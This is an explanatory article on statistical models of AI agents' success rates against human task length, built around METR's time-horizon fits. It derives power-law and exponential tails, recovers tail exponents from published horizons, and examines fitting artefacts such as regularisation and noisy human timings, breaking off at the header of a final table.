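# Power-law tails in logistic fits of AI success against task length

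## How success is fitted against task length

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, running commands and editing files until it submits an answer. Agents usually succeed on tasks that take a skilled person a few minutes, but succeed much less often on tasks that take a day. The usual summary of this decline is the agent's time horizon, which is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the agent succeeds half the time. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit, introduced the measure in March 2025. It estimates the time horizon by fitting a curve to the agent's successes and failures.

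The same curve extends to tasks of a week or a month, where there are hardly any data. At those lengths, it falls roughly as a power of task length. If the chance of failure per minute of work were constant, success would instead fall exponentially, which is much faster. Judging between the two requires some knowledge of how the curve is made.

### Timing people, then running agents

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take from a minute to 30 hours. For example, writing a script to convert a data file is a 56-minute task, and speeding up a program for testing trading strategies is an 8-hour one. The remaining seven are machine learning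 research problems, each rated at 8 hours.

Each task's rating is its human time, t. For most tasks longer than a minute, METR paid professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt the task and timed them. It dropped the failed attempts and took the geometric mean of the successful times. If one attempt took an hour and another took four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. David Rein of METR explained in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that the geometric mean keeps people who take far longer than others from dominating the figure.

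Dropping failed human attempts discards information, because a competent person getting stuck is some evidence that the task is long. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are probably too short, especially for long tasks, where often fewer than half the human attempts succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that counting failed attempts raises agents' horizons by 28–47%.

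Agents then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each in the original study. A program scores every attempt, and METR converts numeric scores to success or failure using a threshold based on human performance. Because every attempt counts as one or the other, an agent that completes most of a long task has usually failed it.

Task length is measured by how long the task takes a person, not how long the agent runs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A task that takes a person eight hours counts as an eight-hour task even if an agent finishes it in one.

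### Odds and horizons

The fit works with odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A success rate of 80% is odds of 4, a rate of 50% is odds of 1, and a rate of 20% is odds of 1/4. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at each of three invented tasks:

| Invented task | Human time | Successes in 10 attempts | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the date format in a script | 15 minutes | 8 | 4 |
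| Write a program that reads log files | 1 hour | 5 | 1 |
| Build a small booking website | 4 hours | 2 | 1/4 |

Each time the task gets four times longer, the odds drop to a quarter. Logistic regression, the method METR uses, assumes a regularity of this kind: for a given agent, every doubling of human time multiplies the odds by the same factor. Kwa and colleagues write the assumption in a form equivalent to

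log(odds) = β · (log h − log t)

where h and β are two numbers that belong to the agent. When t equals h the right-hand side is zero, so the odds are 1 and the agent succeeds half the time. That makes h the 50% horizon. The slope β says how steeply the odds fall as tasks get longer. In the table h is one hour and β is 1. Real results are never so tidy, and fitting means searching for the h and β under which the recorded successes and failures would have been most probable.

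The result is a success curve, S(t), which gives the share of attempts the agent is predicted to complete on tasks that take a human time t. The 80% horizon is the human time at which S(t) equals 0.8, which is 15 minutes for the invented agent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, had almost the same results in the first version of the study, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes.

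These are two readings from one curve, so they are linked. In its note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) pointed out that an agent's 80% horizon can fall when the agent improves on tasks it seldom completes. New successes on long tasks flatten the whole curve, so it starts falling at shorter task lengths. Results on short tasks also help set the curve's height at longer lengths where nobody has tested the agent.

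When a model succeeds on 50% of tasks of a given length, its chance of success can still vary widely from task to task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) defines the success curve as an average over tasks that take humans the same time. It also reports that repeated attempts by one agent at one task all ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the fitted curve gave the true chance of success for each task and the attempts were independent.

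### The hazard rate

Another way to describe the decline is with the hazard rate, which is the chance that an attempt fails in the next moment of task time, given no failure so far. Task time is progress through the task measured in human-minutes, so a fast agent covers many human-minutes in one minute on the clock.

The simplest assumption is that the hazard rate stays constant. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) sets out a version with separate steps. If a task has n independent steps and the agent gets each one right with probability 1 − ε, it completes the task with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1% per step, the chance of success halves every 69 steps, so it is one half at 69 steps and a quarter at 138. This decline is exponential. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, about 1.15% of the attempts still on track fail in each human-minute.

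The hazard rate may change during a task. If an agent's main weakness is misreading instructions, most of its failures will come early, and an attempt that gets past the first few minutes has a good chance of reaching the end. If an agent loses track of its earlier work, its hazard rate rises as the task goes on.

### Why the axis is logarithmic

The tasks run from about a second to 30 hours, a factor of more than 100,000. On a linear axis 30 centimetres wide, every task under a minute would fall within the first fifth of a millimetre. A logarithmic axis gives equal space to equal ratios, so 1 minute and 2 minutes are as far apart as 10 hours and 20 hours.

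A logarithmic axis also suits the formula, which makes the log of the odds of success a straight line on that axis. The formula therefore assumes that each doubling of task length changes the log odds by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian found this roughly true of METR's tasks, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for agents.

The logistic curve is S-shaped when success rate is plotted against this axis. The log odds follow a straight line, which can rise or fall without limit, but a success rate must stay between 0 and 1, so its curve flattens at both ends.

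The exponential curve also looks S-shaped on a logarithmic axis, but for a different reason. On an ordinary axis, it drops fastest at the very beginning. On a logarithmic axis, the first doublings, from one second to two to four, add almost no task time, so the agent has almost no opportunity to fail and the curve stays near the top. At the 50% horizon, one more doubling adds as much task time as everything before it, and success drops from 50% to 25%. After a few more doublings, success is close to zero and the curve flattens out.

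For two agents with a 50% horizon of one hour, one following the logistic curve in the table and the other a constant hazard rate, the success rates compare as follows:

| Human time | Logistic curve (β = 1) | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99% |
| 15 minutes | 80% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 6% |

Ten attempts at a 15-minute task cannot distinguish an 80% success rate from an 84% one. The difference between the curves shows up on long tasks, which are few and expensive to build. The logistic curve also has an advantage in any comparison of fit because its slope is adjustable. According to *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), METR's curve avoids assuming strict exponential decay but needs one more free parameter per model.

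### What the tasks cover

In January 2026 METR enlarged the set of tasks to 228, adding 73 and removing 15. Most published horizons are based on this version, called Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). Its tasks fall into 79 families of similar problems. An agent that is good at one kind of puzzle would gain unfairly if the suite held many variants of it, so METR gives each task in a family of n a weight of 1/√n. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

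METR's suite has few long tasks, and none is longer than 30 hours. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks rated at 8 hours or more, and the other ratings are estimates. The Decoder reported that only five tasks are rated at 16 hours or more, and METR labels horizons above 16 hours unreliable on this suite. This scarcity makes estimates of long horizons very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added far longer tasks, the TH2 tasks, in November 2026.

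### Different tasks, not one task growing

In all of these data, the longer tasks are different tasks from the shorter ones, and they may differ in more than length. In the original results, for example, Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in success rates at about one minute, where the single-step tasks stop and the HCAST tasks start. The slope of a fitted curve therefore combines the effect of length with the effect of anything else that changes as tasks get longer.

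The invented agent completes 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. These figures give a hazard rate within a four-hour task only if its first hour is as hard as a whole one-hour task. In that case, 60% of the attempts that survive the first hour fail in the next three. The fit can't be used to test this assumption, because it includes only the final result of each attempt, not when a failed attempt went wrong.

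Stringing short tasks together does not make a long task. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Debugging a complex system is closer to what METR means by a long task, because each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

A work week is 40 hours, and Kwa and colleagues count a work month as 167 working hours. The week is a third longer than the longest task in TH1.1, and the month is more than five times longer. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, a month-long task is about 14 times the length at which it succeeds half the time. METR warns that work on this scale also differs in kind, since most month-long projects involve other people and every task in the suite is self-contained. But anyone deciding whether to hand such a project to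 an agent needs some estimate, and the fitted curve gives one for any length. What success rate should one predict for a task of a week or a month, given an h and a β fitted to tasks of seconds to a day?

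## Deriving the two tails

The logistic fit describes the log odds of success, but a forecast for a month-long task requires the success rate. A few lines of algebra convert the log odds to a success rate and yield the power law.

### Odds fall as a power of task length

Writing S for the success rate on tasks of human time t, the fit that Kwa and colleagues introduced is

log(S / (1 − S)) = β · (log h − log t)

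with natural logarithms throughout. The right-hand side equals log((h/t)^β), so taking exponentials of both sides gives

S / (1 − S) = (h/t)^β

The left-hand side is the odds of success. On the fitted curve the odds are therefore exactly a power of task length, for one-second tasks as much as for month-long ones. Solving for S gives the log-logistic curve:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) writes METR's fit the same way. Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate p, which METR calculates as h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β). With β = 1, the 10% horizon is nine times h.

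Under the formula, the success rate on tasks c times longer than h equals the failure rate on tasks c times shorter than h. For example, if an agent fails 20% of tasks a quarter as long as its 50% horizon, the curve gives it a 20% success rate on tasks four times as long as the horizon. This symmetry comes from the choice of formula, and the data barely test it, since METR concedes that its tasks hardly constrain the right-hand end of the curve. The formula has better support inside the measured range, where Nguyen and Fithian found the log odds close to a straight line above 30 minutes, and the tail follows from assuming that this line continues.

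### When success itself follows a power law

Since a success rate can't exceed 1, it can't follow the same power law as the odds everywhere. Rearranging the odds equation shows how far apart they are:

S = (h/t)^β · (1 − S)

When the success rate S is small, 1 − S is close to 1, so S is nearly equal to the odds, S/(1 − S) = (h/t)^β. This power law is a useless approximation at 50% success, where it gives 100%, but it gives 11.1% when success is 10% and 1.01% when success is 1%.

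The steepness of the curve can be compared with a power law in the same way. The local exponent is the percentage by which success falls when a task gets 1% longer. For a pure power law it is the same number at every length. To find it for the log-logistic curve, let u = (t/h)^β, so that log S = −log(1 + u). Making the task 1% longer raises u by β%, which lowers S by β · u/(1 + u) per cent. Since u/(1 + u) is the failure rate, the local exponent is

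β · (1 − S)

| Success rate | Task length if β = 1 | Pure power law gives | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | h/9 | 900% | 0.1β |
| 50% | h | 100% | 0.5β |
| 20% | 4h | 25% | 0.8β |
| 10% | 9h | 11.1% | 0.9β |
| 1% | 99h | 1.01% | 0.99β |

A reasonable rule is to trust the power law once success is below 10%, where it overstates success by at most a ninth and the local exponent is within 10% of β. Tasks may have to be much longer than the agent's horizon to reach that point. An agent with a 12-hour horizon and β = 1 reaches 10% at 108 hours, or nearly three work weeks. If β is 0.8, it does so at about 187 hours. A week-long task is too short for the power law to be a good approximation for such an agent, so it requires the full formula.

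### A constant hazard rate

For the other tail, start with the hazard rate and suppose that it has the same value λ throughout a task. In a short stretch of task time dt, a fraction λ·dt of the attempts still on track fail. The share on track therefore shrinks at a rate proportional to itself:

dS/dt = −λS, which gives S(t) = e^(−λt)

At the 50% horizon S is one half, so λ = (log 2)/h, where log 2 is about 0.693. Substituting this gives the exponential curve S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

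A constant rate is a special case of the model in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, where Ududec splits a task into n necessary steps, each with a probability of succeeding given that the earlier steps succeeded. The chance of completing the task is the product of these probabilities. This equals e^(−H), where H is the sum of the steps' surprisals, and a step's surprisal is minus the logarithm of its probability. If all steps are equally risky, H grows in proportion to task length, which gives the exponential curve.

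For the log-logistic curve, H must be log(1 + (t/h)^β), which on long tasks is close to β · log(t/h). Each doubling of length then adds the same amount to H, whether from one day to two or from one month to two. This is a strong condition on a chain of necessary steps, because the second month of a two-month project can add no more risk than the second day of a two-day one. In Ududec's own model, H grows as a power of the number of steps. For a single task, any positive power eventually makes success fall faster than a power law.

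### The case for the exponential curve

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (May 2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford argued for a constant hazard rate. He describes a long task as a chain of subtasks, where failing any one of them fails the task. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive isotope but measured in human working time.

Ord requires that the chance of success not depend on how one divides the work, even if the pieces are unequal. An hour-long task should have the same chance of success whether it is treated as six 10-minute tasks or as one 20-minute task and forty 1-minute tasks. This means that S(a + b) = S(a) · S(b) for any two lengths a and b. Exponentials are the only declining curves that satisfy this. With β = 1 and a one-hour horizon, the log-logistic curve gives 33% for a two-hour task, though two one-hour tasks in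 a row have only a 25% chance of both succeeding. Using the log-logistic curve therefore requires explaining why a two-hour task is easier than two one-hour tasks. The second hour may benefit from what the agent learned in the first, or the two-hour tasks in the suite may be easier per hour.

Ord also favored the exponential because it is the simplest survival curve, with one parameter where METR's has two. He drew exponential curves over METR's charts for six agents and judged by eye that they fitted about as well overall, better for some agents and worse for others. He called for a formal comparison. The exponential also passed a small quantitative test. A constant hazard rate fixes the 80% horizon at log 0.8/log 0.5, or 0.32, of the 50% horizon, whereas METR's curve needs its second parameter to set this ratio. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the exponential gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes,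 against METR's estimate of 15, a difference Ord put within the noise.

A constant hazard rate doesn't imply that agents are poor at recovering from their mistakes, though Ord took the good fit as a hint that they are. Suppose an agent notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, as reliably late in a task as early on. Its hazard rate drops to a tenth of what it was, its horizon grows tenfold, and the curve is still exponential. To bend the curve, recovery would have to get better as the task goes on. There is some evidence that newer models recover better than older ones. In samples of failed attempts, Kwa and colleagues found that an older GPT-4 had kept repeating failed actions in 12 of 31, while OpenAI's later o1 had done so in 2 of 32.

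Ord also pointed out that METR's 50% and 80% horizons had doubled at almost the same pace, about every seven months. A hazard rate that halves every seven months would explain this. So would a log-logistic curve with a growing h and a fixed β, since the ratio between its horizons depends only on β. The shared pace therefore doesn't favour either curve.

Jacob Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* replies directly to the argument from simplicity. Longer tasks have more subtasks, so they are more likely to contain a very hard one. Hilton's model assumes that only the hardest subtask matters. The task gets n random numbers, one for the difficulty of each subtask, and the agent gets m random numbers from the same distribution. The agent succeeds if the highest number overall is one of its own. Each of the m + n numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance of success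 is m/(m + n). If n is proportional to human time t, this equals 1/(1 + t/h), the log-logistic curve with β = 1.

Hilton's model therefore also has one free parameter per agent, and it predicts β, whereas METR fits it. The slopes from METR's 2025 data were mostly a little below 1, which Hilton attributed to noise in the task times. Neither model is realistic. Hilton noted that an agent can recover from small errors, which a constant hazard rate doesn't account for, and that it can also fail on a subtask easier than the hardest one. In reply, Ord found it odd to compare the agent's best draw with the task's hardest subtask, and preferred to model a task as a series of unequal challenges that the agent must pass one by one. Ord also called the constant hazard rate a null hypothesis and expected another model to outperform it. Ord had abandoned the constant rate by February 2026, in *Hazard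 Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

Simplicity therefore doesn't decide between the exponential and the power law. The remaining argument for the exponential is the chain model, which plausibly describes a single task but is a weaker guide to a curve fitted to many tasks of unequal difficulty.

### What doubling the length does

The two curves have different rules of thumb. On the log-logistic curve, doubling the length of a task divides the odds of success by 2^β. On the exponential curve, it squares the success rate. Starting from the 50% horizon, with β = 1:

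| Task length | Log-logistic odds | Log-logistic success | Exponential success |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2h | 1/2 | 33% | 25% |
| 4h | 1/4 | 20% | 6.3% |
| 8h | 1/8 | 11% | 0.39% |
| 16h | 1/16 | 5.9% | 0.0015% |

Under the exponential model, doubling the task length squares the success rate, so 99% becomes 98%, while 1% becomes 0.01%. Under the log-logistic model, doubling the length halves the odds of success, which cuts a small success rate by about half, however small it already is. By 16h the log-logistic success rate is almost 4,000 times the exponential one.

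Ord used the squaring rule to explain why an agent that can do a day's work half the time can't just do it twice to produce two days' work.

### Where the curves cross

Both curves pass through 50% at h by construction. On either side of h, the higher curve is the one with less accumulated hazard, which is the quantity H in S = e^(−H). For the exponential curve, H is a straight line, 0.693 · t/h. For the log-logistic curve with β up to 1, H is log(1 + (t/h)^β), which rises ever more slowly. The two values of H are equal at zero and at h, so the log-logistic H lies above the straight line between those points and below it after h. The log-logistic curve therefore predicts a lower success rate than the exponential for tasks shorter than h and a higher one for longer tasks.

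The two curves also differ considerably below h, where tasks are short and reliability is high. If h is one hour, the 99% horizon is 52 seconds on the exponential curve. On the log-logistic curve, it is 36 seconds with β = 1 and under 12 seconds with β = 0.8.

A β slightly above 1 changes which curve is higher only for very short tasks. At β = 1.1, the log-logistic curve is also higher than the exponential curve below about 3% of h, by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The log-logistic curve stays higher everywhere above h until β exceeds 2 · log 2, or about 1.39. For larger β, the exponential curve is higher just above h, and the log-logistic curve overtakes it at longer task lengths.

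### Hazard rates and straight lines

The hazard rate at any point on a success curve is its local exponent divided by t. For the log-logistic curve that is

β · (1 − S) / t

which approaches β/t on long tasks. John D. Cook's blog post *The Lindy effect* (2012) gives the same form, a constant divided by t, for a lifetime that follows a pure power law.

When β = 1, the hazard rate simplifies to 1/(h + t). An agent with a one-hour horizon then starts with a hazard rate of 1.67% per human-minute, which falls to 0.83% after an hour and 0.17% after nine hours. An exponential agent with the same horizon has a constant rate of about 1.15%. The log-logistic agent's rate is higher for the first 27 minutes and lower after that, and the two cumulative hazards are equal at one hour. If β is above 1, the rate rises briefly before it falls. At β = 1.1, it peaks when t is about an eighth of h.

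These are hazard rates of the curve. They give the risk within a single task only if a short task is as hard as the opening of a longer one, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption. Without that assumption, a falling rate may result only from mixing tasks with different constant rates.

When success is plotted against task length with only the success axis logarithmic, the exponential curve is a straight line and the log-logistic curve flattens out. With both axes logarithmic, the log-logistic curve starts level and then bends into a straight line that falls with slope β. The exponential curve keeps getting steeper on those axes, because its local exponent is 0.693 · t/h, which is 0.7 at the 50% horizon and 6.9 at ten times that length. Palaeontologists use the same plots to study how long species last. *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) recommends checking which axes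 give the straightest line, and concludes that extinction among even-toed hoofed mammals is memoryless, meaning that the hazard rate is constant.

A log-log plot of the odds against task length is better for agents. The log-logistic curve is straight everywhere on this plot, so the test doesn't require tasks on which success is rare. The exponential curve starts with a slope of 1, which rises to 1.39 at h and nearly 3 at four times h. On short tasks it is therefore almost the same as a log-logistic curve with β = 1, so success on those tasks is weak evidence about the tail. Because the exponential curve's slope rises above 1 on longer tasks, a logistic fit with plenty of data and accurate task times would give a β above 1 if one constant hazard rate held for all tasks.

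### The infinite mean

On an endless task, how far an attempt gets on average before it fails, measured in human time, is the area under the success curve. For the exponential curve, this is h/0.693, or about 1.44 times the 50% horizon. For the log-logistic curve with β at or below 1, it is infinite. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023), a paper on why things that have lasted long tend to last longer still, makes the general point that a power-law tail with an exponent of 1 or less has an infinite mean, although its median is finite.

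The mean is infinite because a few attempts get extremely far, even though half of all attempts fail by h and every attempt fails eventually. The average grows very slowly as longer attempts are counted. With β = 1 and a one-hour horizon, counting progress only up to 30 hours gives an average of 3.4 hours. Raising the limit to a work month gives 5.1 hours, and raising it to 80,000 hours, a forty-year career, gives 11.3. The calculation also treats the curve as describing how far single attempts get, which again requires the prefix assumption, and METR warns against reading even the 50% horizon as the time an agent can work independently.

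Under that assumption, with β = 1, an attempt that is still on track after time t has an even chance of lasting another t + h. An agent with a one-hour horizon that is still on track eight hours into a task would have an even chance of lasting nine more hours. With a constant hazard rate, it would have an even chance of lasting one more hour, as it did at the start.

The mean is of no use for planning because it depends on differences in β that no test on tasks of up to 30 hours could detect. It is infinite at β = 1 but about ten times the 50% horizon, h, at β = 1.1. Yet on tasks ten times as long as the 50% horizon, the two curves give success rates of 9.1% and 7.4%, respectively.

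## Getting the tail exponent from a fit

METR's headline figures are horizons, not slopes, but two horizons read from the same curve are enough to recover the slope. Call the 50% horizon h50 and the 80% horizon h80. At h80 the odds of success are 4, and the fitted odds are (h50/t)^β, so

4 = (h50/h80)^β

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

β = ln 4 / ln(h50/h80)

where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 4 is about 1.386. Only the ratio of the two horizons matters. A ratio of 4 gives β = 1 exactly, and a ratio of 10 gives 0.6.

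In March 2026 Alexander Barry of METR put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, and his figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. The ratio of the two is 10.3, which has a natural logarithm of 2.33. Dividing 1.386, the log-odds of 80% success, by 2.33 gives a tail exponent of 0.60. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) quoted both horizons for two 2025 OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5, from METR's report on GPT-5.

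| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 3.9 | 1.01 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 1 h 10 min | 10.3 | 0.60 |

The claim that better agents have flatter curves is probably wrong, or at least much too strong. The first three rows use METR's older, smaller task set and a fitting procedure that METR has since corrected. GPT-4, from 2023, also breaks the pattern, since its two horizons on TH1.1 (about 4 minutes and about 37 seconds) give a β between 0.7 and 0.8. In 2025, METR compared slopes across agents on its own tasks and found them consistent at different levels of ability.

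The estimate for Opus 4.6 is also very uncertain. With the 80% horizon fixed at 70 minutes, β would be 0.92 at the lower end of the 50% horizon's confidence interval (5.3 hours) and 0.34 at the upper end (66 hours). This range isn't a proper confidence interval for β, since the two horizons move together when METR resamples its tasks, but it shows that the second decimal place of the estimate means little.

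### Units

The tail exponent β is the slope of the log odds against the natural logarithm of human time. Some authors fit against the base-2 logarithm instead, so their published slope is the change in log odds per doubling of human time. A doubling is ln 2, or about 0.693, of a natural-log unit, so dividing that slope by 0.693 gives β.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 on METR's own tasks. The study sets aside benchmarks where most agents have a slope below 0.25, which it describes as less than a 1.28-fold change in the odds per doubling. Since e^0.25 is 1.28, the slope is measured per doubling of task length. If it were measured per unit of natural log, a slope of 0.25 would change the odds by a factor of 2^0.25, or 1.19, per doubling. Dividing 0.6 by ln 2 (0.693) gives an average exponent of about 0.87.

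This slope of 0.6 happens to look the same as the exponent just calculated for Opus 4.6, but the two numbers describe different curves. Each time the task length doubles, the odds of success fall by a factor of 1.82 with a slope of 0.6 per doubling, and by a factor of 1.52 with an exponent of 0.6. After four doublings, the odds have fallen by a factor of 11 on the first curve and 5 on the second.

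Nguyen and Fithian also express their slopes in terms of the base-2 log of time, while Barry's formula for the horizons requires natural logs. Calculating β from two horizons avoids this mismatch, because a ratio of times has no units.

### How easy tasks set the long tail

A month-long task is 13.9 times as long as Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. Because the log-logistic curve is symmetric around the horizon on a log scale, the predicted success rate on month-long tasks equals the fitted failure rate on tasks 13.9 times shorter than the horizon, or about 52 minutes. The data include no month-long tasks, so the forecast for them comes largely from how often the agent fails at tasks that take a person less than an hour.

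Maximum likelihood gives easy tasks even more influence. The fit penalises each result by minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the curve gave it. An attempt at even odds adds a penalty of 0.69 whether it succeeds or fails. A failure on a task where the curve predicted 99.9% success adds 6.9, as much as ten attempts at even odds. A few such failures flatten the best-fitting curve, because a flatter curve gives them a higher probability.

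For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, a curve with β = 1 predicts about one failure in 720 attempts at one-minute tasks, while a curve with β = 0.6 predicts about one in 50. If the agent does fail one in 50, perhaps because it misread an instruction or the scoring program has a fault, the fit needs a lower β. The same β then applies to long tasks, where these failures may be irrelevant.

Barry tested how much this matters by replacing every result on tasks under 15 minutes with a success and refitting the curve. Although the altered record is strictly better than the real one, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. The two new horizons imply a β between about 0.9 and 1.0.

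For a task of 167 hours, about a month of work, the original fit predicts about 17% success and the altered one about 5 or 6%. Moving the horizon from 12 hours to 9 without changing the slope would have lowered the prediction only to 15%, so nearly all of the drop comes from the steeper slope. A hypothetical agent that never fails an easy task therefore gets a much worse forecast for a month's work than the real agent. This is more plausibly a defect of using one straight line for tasks of a minute and tasks of a month than a fact about agents.

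One possible repair assumes that some failures are unrelated to task length. Barry multiplied the fitted curve by 0.995, so that even a trivial task has a 1 in 200 chance of failure, a figure loosely based on research into human reliability. This helps less than one might hope, as the resulting horizons for Opus 4.6 imply an exponent of about 0.65. Either failures on easy tasks are much more common than 1 in 200, or many of them are on tasks of several minutes, where the agent really is less reliable.

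Something similar happens on other benchmarks when agents come close to a perfect score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, METR found that the slope weakened for the strongest models, which did hardly any worse on the questions that took people longest. METR suggested checking whether mislabelled answers caused one such case. When an agent can answer nearly everything, its few remaining failures may come mostly from faulty questions, which can be any length. Opus 4.6 was close to the limit of TH1.1, so its exponent of 0.6 may be low partly for this reason.

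Long tasks still affect the fit, but they mainly change the horizon rather than the exponent. About 15% of TH1.1 is public, including five machine learning research problems rated at 8 hours. When Barry removed the public tasks, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the agent had done so well on those research problems. The exponent rose from 0.60 to 0.65. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

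### The regularisation error

Until 3 March 2026, METR's published slopes were also too shallow because of a mistake in the fitting code. The code looked for the h and β that made the recorded results most probable, but it also subtracted a penalty proportional to β². This kind of penalty, called regularisation, can be useful when there are too few data to support an extreme estimate. Here it pulled every slope towards zero, though nobody had reason to expect a slope of zero, which would mean that task length makes no difference.

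The penalty lowered 80% horizons for nearly all agents. It made 50% horizons too short for weak agents and too long for strong ones. A strong agent has completed most of the tasks in the suite, so a flatter curve through those successes reaches 50% at a longer task length.

Correcting the mistake reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR first published a 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes for Opus 4.6, which give β = 0.53, so the correction raised the exponent by 0.07. The 2025 figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and GPT-5 predate the correction, and the exponents calculated from them are probably a little low too. Horizons in old charts and news stories may also be uncorrected, so their dates are worth checking. Combining a 50% horizon from before the correction with an 80% horizon from after it would give the wrong exponent.

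### One slope for all agents

METR's standard method fits each agent separately, so a few odd failures can strongly affect an agent's slope. An alternative is to fit a separate horizon for each agent but one slope for all of them.

Barry arrived at this by asking whether a penalty might be justified if it pulled each slope towards the average slope instead of towards zero. To compare versions, Barry left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted the curve to the rest of an agent's results, and predicted its success on the missing family. Predictions kept improving as the pull towards the average got stronger. In the limit, every agent has the same slope, and this version had the lowest error of all the approaches Barry tried, by both squared error and likelihood.

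Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 26 models, splitting the 79 task families into five groups and predicting each group from the other four. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, varying the measure of error and the weight given to large families. The shared slope did better than separate slopes on 11 of the 12.

With a shared slope, the horizons Barry reports for Opus 4.6 imply an exponent of about 0.84 and a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, compared with 0.60 and about 12 hours when the agent has its own slope. The exponent of 0.84 is close to the 0.87 implied by METR's 2025 average, but this isn't independent confirmation, because most of the agents and many of the tasks behind that average are also in the newer data.

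A shared slope predicts better than separate ones because the noise in individual agents' estimates outweighs any real differences between them. Those differences may still exist. If the newest agents had flatter curves, a comparison averaged over more than 20 models, most of them older, might not show it. But using 0.6 for Opus 4.6 means relying on a slope estimated from one agent's results, and such estimates have generally predicted worse than a shared slope.

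The slope at the long end may also be steeper than the average, because Nguyen and Fithian's nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes lowers the slope of any single straight line fitted to the whole range. If the average exponent from one second to 30 hours were 0.84 and that stretch were completely flat, the rest of the line would need an exponent of about 1.1. This is a rough upper bound, since the stretch isn't completely flat. Tasks beyond 30 hours may not follow the same line.

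### Errors in human times

Each task's human time is an estimate, though we have treated it as exact so far. Random errors in these estimates make the fitted slope too shallow.

Suppose the suite has many tasks with a true length of 8 hours, and METR's estimates for them range from 4 to 16. The agent will do better on the tasks rated at 16 hours than their rating suggests, and worse on those rated at 4. Its success rate will then appear to change very little between 4 and 16 hours, which makes the fitted curve flatter.

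The size of the effect depends on how the errors compare with the spread of true lengths. Barry estimated the errors from tasks that several people had completed, and from tasks with both a researcher's guess and a measured time:

- 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of 3 of the true length. Averaging several attempts reduces the error.
- 80% of researchers' guesses fall within about a factor of 4.

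According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of tasks have no usable measured time, and such tasks are more common among the long ones. In an ordinary straight-line regression, errors as large as those in the guessed times would flatten the slope by about 9% if true task lengths were spread evenly on a logarithmic axis from one second to 30 hours, and by more than half if they ran only from 1 hour to 30 hours. A logistic fit won't behave exactly the same way, but the comparison explains why noisy human times have little effect on a slope estimated over the whole suite and a large effect on one that depends on the long tasks.

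This also helps to reconcile two statements from METR. In January 2026, METR wrote that random errors in human times had made little difference to its results, which mainly concerned the growth of horizons over several years. Two months later, Barry found the same for older agents, but found that the errors could matter a great deal for Opus 4.6, whose horizon lies among the few longest tasks.

Barry estimated the effect with SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), which adds noise to the human times because their existing errors can't be removed. Barry made 200 copies of the data at each of several levels of extra noise, fitted the curve to every copy, and recorded how the horizons changed as the noise increased. Extrapolating that trend back to zero noise gives an estimate of the horizons without those errors. The table gives the results for Opus 4.6. The unadjusted horizons for the shared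 slope and some of the 80% horizons are calculated from the percentage changes that Barry lists.

| Fit for Opus 4.6 | Unadjusted 50% / 80% horizons | β | Noise-adjusted 50% / 80% horizons | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
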